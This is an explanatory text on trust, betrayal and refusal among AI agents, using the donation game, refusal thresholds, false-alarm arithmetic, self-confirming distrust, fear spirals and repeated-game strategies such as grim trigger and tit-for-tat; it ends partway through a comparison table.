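# Trust and reciprocity among AI agents, and what refusing distrusted partners does to cooperation

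## Trust, betrayal and refusal: the basic concepts

AI agents are programs that choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal. More and more of them trade, bargain, share information and divide up work with other agents as well as with people. In many of these dealings both sides gain if both do their part, but either side can gain more by taking what the other gives and giving nothing back. An agent can accept that risk or refuse to deal with any partner it expects to cheat. Refusing looks prudent for a single agent, but it is harder to predict what happens when a whole population does it. Cooperation might hold because cheats find nobody to cheat, or it might break down because agents that would have treated each other well never start dealing.

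Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied parts of this question, but they use "trust" and "betrayal" differently, so both terms need to be defined first.

### Trust

In *Can we trust trust*, the sociologist Diego Gambetta (1988) writes that calling someone trustworthy means we think the probability that they will act to our benefit, or at least not harm us, is high enough for us to consider cooperating with them. This probability is the truster's subjective estimate and can be wrong. How high it must be depends on the stakes. An agent that gives a partner a 70% chance of keeping its word might lend it a little computing time but not give it a password.

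Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, keep the threshold but object to reducing trust to a probability. Their example is an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy from her brother's school. The father asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing, not the probability of an assault, because any estimate would depend on them. They also separate doubts about a partner's competence from doubts about its willingness. The distinction also applies to software. A supplier agent that fails one order in ten because its server crashes needs a different response from one that cheats on one order in ten. They also observe that trust comes in degrees, but the decision to rely on someone is all or nothing. This matters for refusal because, near the threshold, a small change in an estimate can end a whole relationship.

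*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) gave economists a way to measure trust, in what is now the standard trust game. Two anonymous players each have $10. The first may send any part of it to the second, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The second may then return any part of what arrived, or nothing. A self-interested second player returns nothing, so a self-interested first player who expects this sends nothing. However, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching page on the experiment, 30 of the 32 first players sent money, $5.16 on average, and on average they lost about fifty cents. Of the 28 second players whose partners had sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent. When a new set of players saw a summary of these results before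 playing, the average amount sent barely changed, but second players returned more and first players finished $1.10 ahead.

A player who sends money in the trust game may be generous rather than trusting. *Verified Trust* (Brülhart and Usunier, 2008) reviews control experiments by the economist James Cox in which the recipient could not return anything. Senders still gave between 61% and 97% of what first players gave in the trust game, which makes it hard to treat the transfers as a measure of trust. In their own test, Brülhart and Usunier made some second players rich and others poor, reasoning that generous senders would favour the poor. Senders did not give significantly more to the poor, and they sent more when they expected more back. Expected returns therefore seem to explain most of the sending, at least among the students they tested, but a single transfer does not show what the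 sender expected.

Perret, Han and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection to game theory in general in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*. They argue that models that count the cooperative move as trust confuse an outcome with one of its causes. Researchers cannot use such models to test whether trust increases cooperation, because the models treat cooperation as trust by definition. They instead define trust as checking on a partner less often.

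From here on, trust means acting on the expectation that a partner will cooperate, at the risk of loss if it does not. Cooperation is only the act, so an agent whose code makes it cooperate with everyone trusts no one, because it expects nothing. Using this definition requires finding out what an agent expects. That is easy in a simulation, where the programmer wrote the expectation down, but not with language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues had copies of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 (all older models now) build rapport with each other. They then measured trust by a psychological questionnaire, by investment games and by how easily one copy persuaded the other. The correlation between what the models stated and what they did ranged from slight to strongly negative, so asking a model whether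 it trusts its partner is a poor way to learn what it will risk.

### Betrayal

People rely on many things that cannot betray them. *Trust and Antitrust*, a 1986 paper by the philosopher Annette Baier, gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. On Baier's account, trusting someone means relying on their good will toward us, whereas the neighbours relied only on a habit. People can also rely on someone's fear without trusting that person. Shoppers who suspect that someone is poisoning the food may still count on security guards to scare the poisoner off. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

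A designer can build a good part of this into an artificial agent. The agent is vulnerable whenever another agent's move can lower its payoff, and its expectation can be a forecast. Baier also treats trust as a three-term relation, in which A trusts B *with* some valued thing C. In her example, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has overstepped, however kindly she meant it. In software, a spending limit or a set of file permissions can define what B may do. A message or a promise can also make B aware that A is relying on it.

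Good will is hard to identify in AI agents. A programmer can create a usable substitute by making one agent's score depend partly on another's, but this doesn't settle whether a language model bears anyone good or ill will. Feelings are at least as hard to identify. The philosopher Zac Cogley points out that theorists have long used the feeling of betrayal to test whether trust was present, while paying little attention to how that feeling differs from disappointment.

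As a working definition, betrayal is defection against a partner who cooperated expecting the same in return, and defection is taking the action that benefits an agent at its partner's expense. This definition leaves out motive and feeling. Some philosophers would find it far too loose. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* reserves the word for relationships that rest partly on a commitment to be loyal, and by that definition two programs that interact only once could hardly betray each other.

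The loose definition has two problems. The first is that it doesn't separate accidents from treachery. Perret and colleagues give their simulated agents a small probability of doing the opposite of what their strategy prescribes, and a partner who sees only the move cannot tell whether it was deliberate. The second is what philosophers call the trickster problem. A con artist relies on his victim's good will, yet nobody would say he trusts her. Cogley holds that no existing account of trust avoids this problem. The definition of trust above doesn't avoid it either, because an agent that plans to defect also acts on the expectation that its partner will cooperate, and also loses if the partner doesn't. The practical fix is to speak of trust only where the agent itself cooperates.

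### The donation game, with the option to refuse

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, neither knowing the other's choice. Game theorists label the four payoffs $T$ for the temptation to defect on a cooperator, $R$ for the reward of mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection (the "punishment") and $S$ for the sucker who cooperates alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

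$$T > R > P > S.$$

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Perret and colleagues call the trust game a one-sided prisoner's dilemma because only the first player risks being betrayed.

The donation game is the simplest version. Each player may pay a cost $c$ to give the other a larger benefit $b$. Take $b = 3$ and $c = 1$. If both pay, each gets 3 and spends 1, which leaves 2. A lone defector keeps the 3 and its victim is left with −1. Cooperating costs exactly 1 whatever the partner does, so the temptation never goes away. Now add a third move: either player may refuse to play, and then both get 0.5, roughly what each could make on its own in the same time. The payoffs, A's first, are these:

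| | B cooperates | B defects | B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **A refuses** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The results depend on the choice of 0.5 as the payoff for being alone. If that payoff were above 2, agents would gain nothing by cooperating. If it were below 0, an agent whose partner was certain to defect would do better to defect too than to walk away.

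Without the option to refuse, distrust and greed look identical, because an agent that fears betrayal and an agent that wants the 3 both defect, and an honest partner gets −1 either way. With that option, a distrustful agent can refuse instead of defecting, which leaves the honest partner with 0.5. The trust game already had such a move, since a first player who sends nothing leaves both players with their $10.

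Now suppose that A and B meet repeatedly. They cooperate for three rounds, earning 2 each time, and B defects in the fourth. A can retaliate by defecting in the fifth round, which gives B −1 if B has gone back to cooperating and 0 if it hasn't. A can instead refuse by sitting out the fifth round, in which case both get 0.5, and A may play with B again in the sixth. Or A can exit, which ends the relationship permanently. A then gets 0.5 a round until it finds a new partner, if it finds one.

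B may lose little, since it can earn another 3 from each stranger who will deal with it. Under exclusion (also called ostracism), many agents refuse B, so it earns only 0.5 a round while they continue to earn 2 from one another. *Trust, Reputation, and Exit in Exchange Relationships* builds on this idea with a model in which an agent's chance of finding a profitable partner depends on its past behaviour. Under certain conditions, only cooperative behaviour is then profitable in the long run.

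In this story A acts after B has betrayed it, but A can also turn B away before B has done anything to it, because it predicts a betrayal. This is anticipatory refusal. A may base the prediction on B's reputation for how it treated others, its resemblance to past cheats, or its code. If the prediction is right, A gets 0.5 instead of −1. If B would have cooperated, the prediction was a false alarm, and A and B each get 0.5 instead of the 2 they could have had by cooperating.

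Refusing a partner in advance has the same payoffs as refusing one after a betrayal. But an agent that refuses after a betrayal has seen its partner defect at least once, whereas one that refuses in advance hasn't seen how the partner would treat it. It can't find out while it keeps refusing, so mistaken distrust can last indefinitely. Refusing in advance may also stop some partners from becoming reliable. Allegra Laboratory's *Trust*, an essay in anthropology, quotes Gambetta's suggestion that trusting someone can bring about the behaviour that seemed necessary before they could be trusted. If he is right, a forecast of how partners behave when nobody trusts them will miss that some would have become reliable if trusted.

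### Measuring stability and fragmentation

The obvious measure of success is the cooperation rate, the share of cooperative moves in the games that are played. It measures current cooperation but does not predict collapse. Cooperation is stable if it also resists invasion by defectors and recovers after mistakes, which are tested separately.

For invasion, researchers put a single defector into a population of cooperators and let agents imitate whoever earns more. In the version that Perret and colleagues use, an agent with payoff $f_A$ copies another with payoff $f_B$ with probability

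$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (f_B - f_A)}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly earnings sway the choice. At $\beta = 0$ the decision is a coin flip. The chance that the newcomer's strategy eventually takes over the whole population is its fixation probability. In a population of $N$ agents, a newcomer that earned exactly what everyone else earns would take over with probability $1/N$, so a common test of resistance is whether the defector's chance falls below that.

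The test for recovery is to make one agent defect by mistake and count the rounds until both sides cooperate again. Some pairs never recover. Perret and colleagues give the example of two agents that both play tit-for-tat, copying the other's last move, so the first mistake ends mutual cooperation. Refusal can also make the effect of a mistake permanent. If each agent refuses for good after a single defection, one mistake permanently lowers the pair's payoff from 2 a round to 0.5.

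Fragmentation is the loss of worthwhile interactions that occurs when agents or groups refuse partners who would have cooperated. One measure is the share of pairs that do not interact, out of all pairs in which both agents would have cooperated. Another is the number of disconnected groups, where two agents are in the same group if they deal with each other directly or are linked through a chain of other agents.

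These measures can differ greatly. In a group of ten agents, for example, each of the 45 possible pairs might have one chance to play the donation game.

| Population | Cooperation rate | Average payoff per agent per pairing | Willing pairs that do not interact | Disconnected groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cooperators, no refusals | 100% | 2.00 | 0 of 45 | 1 |
| Ten cooperators in two groups of five that refuse each other | 100% | 1.17 | 25 of 45 | 2 |
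| Nine cooperators and a defector, no refusals | 90% | 1.80 | 0 of 36 | 1 |
| Nine cooperators who all refuse the defector | 100% | 1.70 | 0 of 36 | 2 |

The two groups of five have a perfect cooperation rate, the same as the undivided population. More than half of the possible pairs never play, but the rate does not count refused games. The agents in the two groups earn far less than those in the undivided population, and less even than those in the population that lets a defector exploit everybody.

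Counting groups doesn't settle the matter, because nine cooperators who shun one defector also make two groups, and no willing pair has lost anything. Average payoff can also mislead by hiding who earns more. Shunning the defector lowers the average from 1.80 to 1.70, since an exploited exchange creates 2 units between the two players and a refused one only 1. But if nobody refuses the defector, it earns 3 per pairing and the cooperators 1.67, so agents that imitate success will become defectors. Shunning removes that advantage, since the defector then earns 0.5 and the cooperators 1.83.

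Counting every refused game as a failure to cooperate would give the divided population a score of 44%, which seems fair. But it would also lower the score of the population that shuns its defector to 80%, even though refusing to play with a defector is sensible.

Even a genuine cooperative move by a language model may not mean much. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that current models are not very strategic, so cooperation in a toy prisoner's dilemma may reflect incompetence at pursuing a goal. It recommends testing separate properties of an agent, including how well it judges others' trustworthiness, what it assumes about strangers and how easily others can exploit it. These distinctions matter for refusal because two agents may turn away the same number of partners, one because it spots cheats accurately and the other because it distrusts everyone.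 Only the second is likely to split a population of cooperators.

The share of willing pairs that do not interact is therefore the most direct measure of fragmentation, but it is also the hardest to obtain because it depends on what agents would have done in games they never played. In a simulation, researchers can read each agent's strategy or rerun the game with refusal switched off. In a laboratory, they can make two trained agents or two language models play each other, though removing the option to refuse may itself change how they behave. In a live market, there is usually no evidence of how a refused deal would have gone.

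## Theory of a single decision: when a predicted betrayal justifies refusal

Suppose agent A is about to play the donation game once with B. A will not cheat, so it can only cooperate or refuse. The better choice depends on the payoffs and on how likely B is to cooperate. A modest error in estimating that likelihood can reverse the choice, and an agent that repeats the decision every round can lose most of its honest partners through errors that each look minor.

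### The refusal threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that B cooperates if the two play, and let $L$ be A's payoff from refusing. Cooperating gives A the reward $R$ with probability $p$ and the sucker's payoff $S$ otherwise, so A should cooperate when

$$pR + (1-p)S > L, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{L-S}{R-S}.$$

With $R = 2$, $S = -1$ and $L = 0.5$, the threshold is 1.5/3, or 0.5. A should refuse B only if it thinks betrayal is more likely than not. The chance that B refuses makes no difference, because if B refuses, A gets 0.5 whatever it chose.

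The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, reaches the same rule by treating trust as a bet. A rational agent places the bet if the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing exceeds the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. In one of his examples, a Norwegian shipowner phones the London merchant bank Hambros and asks for £200,000 within half an hour to free a ship from a repair yard. The manager arranges the payment in minutes, with no contract. If the shipowner's future business is worth, say, £2,000 to the bank, the manager must be more than 99% sure of repayment for the bet to be rational.

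The threshold also depends on what A could earn alone. If that were 1.5 instead of 0.5, A should require a probability of 0.83 that B will cooperate. Two agents with the same opinion of B can therefore be right to make different choices. In *On the Reliability of Trusting*, the economist Harvey James (2001) describes a version by Snijders and Keren that replaces money with utility, so that regret at having trusted the wrong partner counts as part of the loss. If A could earn 0.5 alone and regret made exploitation as bad as −2, the threshold would rise to 0.625.

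The rule applies only to agents with some reason not to cheat, such as a built-in constraint or the prospect of a lasting relationship. Against a partner who cooperates with probability $p$, defecting has an expected payoff of $3p$ and cooperating has one of $3p - 1$, so a purely selfish agent would never cooperate in a single game. It would defect whenever $p$ was above 1/6 and refuse otherwise.

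James objects that Coleman's rule doesn't explain where the estimate $p$ comes from and leaves out alternatives to walking away, such as monitoring. An agent can often find out more before deciding. Coleman points out that information is useful for moving an estimate away from the point where the decision could go either way, and the example supports this. If $p$ is 0.9, cooperating blindly yields 1.7 on average, and knowing B's move in advance would raise that to 1.85, so A should give up at most 0.15 for the knowledge. If $p$ is 0.5, the same knowledge is worth 0.75.

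### Acting on an imperfect prediction

In practice, A's estimate might come from a predictor that flags likely betrayers and makes mistakes. Let $q$ be the share of betrayers among potential partners, $t$ the share of them that the predictor flags, and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of honest partners that it flags. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged partner would have cooperated:

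$$P(\text{cooperates} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{(1-q)f}{(1-q)f + qt}.$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 partners are betrayers and a predictor flags 90 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, it also flags 180 of the 900 honest partners. Two thirds of the flagged partners would therefore have cooperated, and cooperating with every flagged partner gives A an average payoff of 1, twice the payoff from refusing. A would do better to ignore the predictor, even though it flags 90% of betrayers. If the predictor's false-alarm rate falls to 5%, it flags only 45 honest partners, who make up one third of the flagged group. Cooperating with flagged partners then gives an average payoff of 0, so A should refuse them.

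| Betrayers | False-alarm rate | Flagged partners who would cooperate | Payoff from cooperating with a flagged partner | Average payoff if A refuses everyone flagged | Average payoff if A refuses no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 67% | 1.00 | 1.57 | 1.70 |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 0.50 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 10% | 5% | 33% | 0.00 | 1.77 | 1.70 |
| 1% | 5% | 85% | 1.54 | 1.91 | 1.97 |

The last row uses the same predictor as the third, in a population with a tenth as many betrayers, and refusal has become a mistake again. In general, refusing flagged partners pays only if

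$$f < t \cdot \frac{q}{1-q} \cdot \frac{L-S}{R-L}.$$

If 10% of partners are betrayers, refusal is justified only if the false-alarm rate is below 10%, and if 1% are, the rate must be below about 0.9%. So if refusal drives betrayers out of a population, the predictor that justified it may no longer be accurate enough.

Adjusting a predictor to raise fewer false alarms usually makes it miss more real betrayals. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes this tradeoff in military warning systems, which can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or the reverse. More money can reduce both errors, but on a fixed budget, reducing one usually increases the other.

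A's calculation also leaves out B's loss from a false alarm. In the third row, refusing a flagged partner raises A's average payoff by 0.5. But one in three flagged partners is honest and loses 1.5 when refused, an average loss of 0.5 per refusal, so honest agents as a group gain nothing. Refusal can still benefit them if it deters cheating, but A's payoff is not evidence that it does.

### How false alarms add up

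A 5% false-alarm rate looks tolerable for a single decision. Now let two honest agents deal with each other every round, each checking the other beforehand, and let any refusal be permanent. If their errors are independent, both checks come out clean with probability $0.95^2 = 0.9025$. The chance that the pair is still cooperating after 20 rounds is

$$0.9025^{20} \approx 0.13.$$

More than half of such pairs have split up by the seventh round. Over 20 rounds, each agent earns about 22 on average, compared with 40 if neither ever checked. For 90% of honest pairs to last 20 rounds, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.26%.

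Most of the damage comes from making refusal permanent. If each alarm cancelled only the current round, the same two agents would earn about 37 of the possible 40.

The assumption that errors are independent matters as much as the error rate. Suppose instead that the predictor reacts to something fixed, such as an agent's writing style, so it makes the same mistake about the same agent every time. About 90% of honest pairs would then last all 20 rounds, and the rest would never start. There would be much less fragmentation overall, but the mistaken refusals would fall on the same few agents. If everyone used the same predictor, everyone would refuse those agents.

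### Distrust that confirms itself

Mistaken distrust can last because refusing a partner cuts off the evidence that would correct the mistake. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which was burnt by a hot stove lid and then avoided cold ones too.

Suppose A is a simple learner whose partner, B, cooperates in 80% of rounds. B is then worth an average of 1.4 a round to A, well above the 0.5 that A earns alone. A tracks its average payoff from B and permanently stops dealing with B if that average falls below 0.5. Each cooperative move puts A 1.5 ahead of what it would have earned alone and each defection puts it 1.5 behind, so A stops as soon as B's defections outnumber its cooperative moves. By the standard formula for such a random walk, the chance that A ever abandons B, a partner it should have kept, is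 0.2/0.8, or 25%, and most of these breaks happen after the first round.

Overestimates of a partner do not last. If B cooperated in only 20% of rounds, A might be lucky at first, but it would keep playing and eventually find out. Denrell makes the general point in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that learners that avoid whatever they rate badly correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. He extends the result to learners that merely reduce contact, so giving a distrusted partner fewer jobs rather than none does not remove the bias. The effect does not require a suspicious temperament, since the learner above has no bias in its design. Denrell and March offer it as an alternative explanation for behaviour that others attribute to traits such as risk aversion.

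Psychologists find the same asymmetry among people. According to *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, bad first impressions outlast good ones because people stop seeing those they dislike, but bad impressions are more likely to change where people are frequently exposed to one another. *Undersociality*, a review of human social behaviour, adds that people tend to underestimate how warmly others will respond to them, partly because they don't find out when they avoid someone. Agents that have to work together whatever they think of each other should therefore correct mistaken distrust more easily than agents that choose their partners freely.

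Refusal may also waste what an agent has already learned. Meyer and Zwiebel (2007), in *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, model a decision-maker who accepts or rejects a series of opportunities. Each acceptance makes later judgements more precise, but a single rejection resets the decision-maker's information to its starting level. This reset seems realistic for partners that change quickly, as software does when its owner updates it.

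Such a pair ends up in what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*). Each player does the best it can given its beliefs, and those beliefs need to be correct only about the situations that actually arise. This is a weaker requirement than Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its strategy alone, given what the others would really do. If A believes that B would defect, A's best choice is to refuse. B then never gets to move, so A never observes anything that contradicts its belief, even if B would have cooperated every time.

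An agent can also correct a mistaken prediction by reasoning about its partner's payoffs. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) develops a stricter equilibrium concept in which players also use what they know about one another's payoffs. For instance, if A knew that B would forfeit a large deposit by cheating, A could infer that B would cooperate, even if the two had never dealt with each other.

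### Testing a distrusted partner

The obvious remedy is to give distrusted partners an occasional trial. Suppose B either always cooperates, with probability $p$, or always defects, so that one game reveals which. If B defects, the trial costs A 1.5 compared with refusing. If B cooperates, A gains 1.5 in that round and in every later one. With $n$ rounds ahead, counting the trial itself, a trial pays if

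$$p > \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

This threshold is 50% for a single round, as before, but falls to 17% with five rounds ahead and to under 5% with twenty. An agent that expects a long relationship should therefore be willing to try partners that it would be right to refuse in a single game.

Trials can also continue indefinitely at a low rate. If A plays a distrusted partner in a random 5% of rounds, it loses an average of 0.075 a round to a real cheat, and a partner it has misjudged waits an average of 20 rounds for a trial. The cheat earns only 0.625 a round from A, far below the 2 that honest agents earn from each other.

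Trying out a partner is harder to justify when one betrayal can do great harm. If being exploited meant a loss of 1,000, as it might when A hands over a password, A would need to be about 97% sure of B before trying it, even with twenty rounds ahead. A can lower the stakes of the trial, but a cheat has little reason to cheat for small stakes, so good behaviour in a small trial is weak evidence about a large one. Good behaviour under supervision can mislead too. In James's model a monitored worker is more likely to do the agreed work than a trusted one, so a clean record under monitoring may not carry over once it ends. One game also doesn't reliably show whether a real partner is honest, since an honest one may make a mistake.

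### Mutual fear

So far only A has feared betrayal. When both sides fear it, each also has to worry about what the other's fear will make it do. Game theorists study this with the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can desert to catch a hare alone. In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation is each player's best outcome. The donation game becomes a stag hunt if anyone who defects on a cooperator pays a fine of 2, which lowers the temptation payoff from 3 to 1. A player who expects cooperation then prefers to cooperate, but one who expects defection and cannot refuse to play still prefers to defect and get 0 rather than −1. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and players can end up in the worse one only because they fear defection.

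In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling asked whether such fears can build on each other when both players calculate rationally.

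In his simplest model they cannot. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some chance of attacking by mistake or irrationally, and both know these chances. If both are 20%, neither side attacks deliberately. If one rises to 80%, the other side attacks in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks too. Fear adds nothing to the basic risk unless one side's chance exceeds 50%, at which point war is certain.

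Fear builds up gradually once each side relies on an imperfect warning system. A side that feels more threatened sets its alarm to go off on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. This makes the other side less safe, so it does the same. Both would be better off with less sensitive alarms, but Schelling doubts that they could enforce an agreement to use them, because an alarm's sensitivity depends partly on how each side will interpret future evidence, which nobody can inspect. He suggests changing things that both sides can see, such as reducing one's own ability to attack by surprise or even paying to improve the other side's warning system. AI agents that share their code might find such an agreement easier to enforce, a question that belongs to the theory of agents that predict each other.

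Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that a very small chance of real hostility can be enough to make everyone hostile. Two countries decide at the same moment whether to arm. If neither does, both get 0. Staying unarmed against an armed opponent costs $d$, and being the only one armed brings a small gain $\mu$. Arming itself costs $c$, which differs between countries and which each keeps private. A country with $c$ below $\mu$ arms whatever the other does. All the others would rather that nobody armed, but a country that expects its opponent to arm with probability $p$ will arm too if

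$$c \le (1-p)\mu + pd.$$

For example, suppose $c$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, with $d = 2$ and $\mu = 0.02$. Only 2% of countries are hostile by nature, but a 2% chance of meeting one is enough reason to arm for any country whose cost is below about 0.06. The share that arms is then about 6%. Repeating the reasoning with a 6% chance raises the share to 14%, then 29%, 60% and finally 100%. Both countries can reason through all these steps before either has done anything.

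The spread doesn't always go all the way. Writing $F(c)$ for the share of countries with a cost of $c$ or less, Baliga and Sjöström prove that universal arming is the only equilibrium, however small $\mu$ is, if

$$F(c)\,d \ge c \quad \text{for every possible } c.$$

If this "multiplier condition" fails and $\mu$ is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some countries stay unarmed. The outcome depends on how many countries are nearly hostile. If almost every peaceful country in the example had a cost above 0.5, the chain would stop at its first step, because a 2% risk would lead hardly any of them to arm. The political scientist Robert Jervis had argued that such spirals arise partly because the actors don't understand them. In this model, the spiral happens even though the players understand everything except each other's costs.

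An armed opponent harms a peaceful country, whereas a partner that refuses leaves A with its 0.5. Refusal can still spread as arming does, because it changes who remains willing to play. Suppose 10% of agents are cheats who always play, and the rest are honest. If most honest agents begin to refuse strangers, cheats will make up a larger share of those still willing to play. Once fewer than one in nine honest agents is willing, more than half of the available partners are cheats, and the remaining honest agents should refuse as well. Every honest agent then earns 0.5, even though 90% of the population would have cooperated.

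### When talking stops the spread

Agents that fear each other might say that they mean no harm. Game theorists call such free, non-binding messages cheap talk. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, every country wants its opponent unarmed, so even one that plans to arm has a motive to sound peaceful. They prove that a simple arrangement in which the tougher countries admit to being hawks and the milder ones say they are doves fails, and every country arms.

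They find that the following arrangement works. Countries with the lowest costs of arming, including the hostile ones, say "dove", and so do the great majority with high costs. A small group with costs in between says "hawk". If both countries say "hawk", neither arms. If the messages differ, both arm. If both say "dove", the peaceful majority stay unarmed and the hostile few arm.

The in-between countries, which are nearly hostile, tell the truth because they care most about matching what the other side does, and saying "hawk" removes all doubt about what that will be. Their honesty protects everyone else because it separates them from the countries that say "dove". When two countries have both said "dove", each faces either a peaceful opponent or, rarely, a hostile one, so fear no longer spreads from the hostile countries through the in-between ones to the peaceful ones. An arms race was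 certain without talk, but with talk its probability shrinks towards zero as the share of hostile countries does.

The drawback is that peaceful countries occasionally suffer losses by trusting a liar. Baliga and Sjöström cite the 1935 naval accord, in which Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British one without intending to comply. They show that no arrangement based on talk can prevent all such losses, because a hostile country would never reveal that it is hostile.

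Talk works only if hostile types are rare and the players take the messages seriously, which isn't guaranteed, because ignoring them is always an equilibrium too. The gain from striking first must also be small. If it is large, most players would attack even a peaceful opponent, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which promises are worthless. A single donation game between selfish agents is already a prisoner's dilemma. Finally, the fear must come from doubt about the other side's intentions. If it comes from a faulty warning system, as in Schelling's model, talk doesn't help, because a sincere promise doesn't prevent a false alarm.

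If one country's cost of arming becomes public before the two decide whether to arm, the chain of fear can be prevented, just as it can through talk. In the example above, peace is then possible whenever that country's cost is above about 0.06, which is 94% of the time. In that case, the only opponents that still arm are the 2% that are hostile by nature.

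## Theory of repeated dealings: retaliation, forgiveness and leaving

A selfish agent never cooperates in a single donation game. But if it expects to meet its partner again, it can lose the partner's future cooperation by defecting, and that loss may outweigh the extra payoff of 1. The partner can retaliate, refuse to play, or leave for someone else. Whether this threat keeps the agent cooperating depends on how long the relationship is likely to last and how a defector would fare outside it.

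### How a shared future deters betrayal

Suppose that after each round A and B play another with probability $\delta$, the continuation probability, so that they play $1/(1-\delta)$ rounds on average. A uses a strategy called grim trigger: it cooperates until B defects, and then defects in every later round. If B always cooperates, it earns 2 a round, or $2/(1-\delta)$ in total. If it betrays A, it earns 3 once and nothing afterwards. B does at least as well by cooperating when

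$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 3, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{1}{3}.$$

If A instead answers a betrayal by refusing to play ever again, B still earns 0.5 in each later round. The condition becomes

$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 3 + \frac{0.5\,\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta \ge 0.4.$$

*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives the general rule behind both results. The gain from one betrayal must be no larger than $\delta/(1-\delta)$ times what the betrayer loses in each later round. Here the gain is 1, and B loses 2 a round if A retaliates but only 1.5 if A refuses. Refusal therefore deters B less, although A earns more by refusing (0.5 a round instead of 0). If an agent on its own earned less than 0, refusal would be the harsher punishment.

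The threshold of 1/3 also assumes that B cannot refuse to play. If it can, it will refuse when A keeps defecting, because it earns 0.5 a round alone and 0 by staying. The option to refuse therefore raises the threshold to 0.4, even between agents that would rather retaliate. That is still low, since a pair with a continuation probability of 0.4 plays fewer than two rounds on average.

Grim trigger is the simplest illustration of the folk theorem. Roughly, if players are patient enough and see every move, almost any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce can be sustained in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the donation game with refusal, a player can guarantee itself 0.5.

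### Mistakes and forgiveness

When two agents both play grim trigger, a single mistaken defection ends their cooperation permanently. If each defects by mistake in 1% of rounds, this happens after about 50 rounds on average.

Tit-for-tat looks milder, since an agent that copies its partner's last move goes back to cooperating as soon as its partner does. But if B defects by mistake against another tit-for-tat player, A, then in the next round A copies the defection while B copies A's earlier cooperation. They keep taking turns defecting until another mistake, which may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection.

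In the long run such a pair cooperates only half the time. Every move copies the other player's previous move, except when an error flips it. If the error rate is $\varepsilon$, the chance that a given player cooperates after $n$ rounds is

$$\frac{1 + (1-2\varepsilon)^n}{2}.$$

With a 1% error rate, the share of cooperative moves falls to 75% after about 35 rounds and eventually approaches 50%. Rarer errors delay this decline but don't prevent it. In the long run, all four combinations of moves become equally common, so the average payoff falls from 2 to 1.

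Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by forgiving some defections at random. An agent that uses it always answers cooperation with cooperation, and answers a defection with cooperation with probability $g$. If $g$ is too high, cheating pays. A defection saves the cheat 1 now and, with probability $1-g$, costs it a benefit of 3 in the next round. In a long relationship, cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

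$$3(1-g) \ge 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad g \le \frac{2}{3}.$$

At a forgiveness rate of 2/3, each mistake leads to only half a further defection on average, and two such agents with a 1% error rate cooperate more than 98% of the time. But a partner that always defects still gets cooperation in two rounds out of three. This partner earns 2 a round, as much as an honest one would, while the generous agent loses 0.67 a round.

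Under win-stay, lose-shift, an agent repeats its last move if it earned 2 or 3 and switches if it earned 0 or −1. If B defects by mistake while both are cooperating, A earns −1 and switches to defection, while B earns 3 and defects again. Both then earn 0 and switch, so they cooperate again two rounds after the mistake. Against a constant defector, the agent switches every round, so it cooperates half the time and averages −0.5. It also exploits agents that always cooperate, because if it defects against one by mistake, it earns 3 and keeps defecting.

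An agent can also forgive after refusing, for instance by sitting out one round and then cooperating again. The last column of the table gives long-run averages.

| Answer to a defection | After one mistake, two such agents | Lowest $\delta$ that deters betrayal | Payoff per round against a constant defector (agent, defector) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Never cooperate again | 0.33 | 0, 0 |
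| Tit-for-tat | Take turns defecting | 0.33 | 0, 0 |
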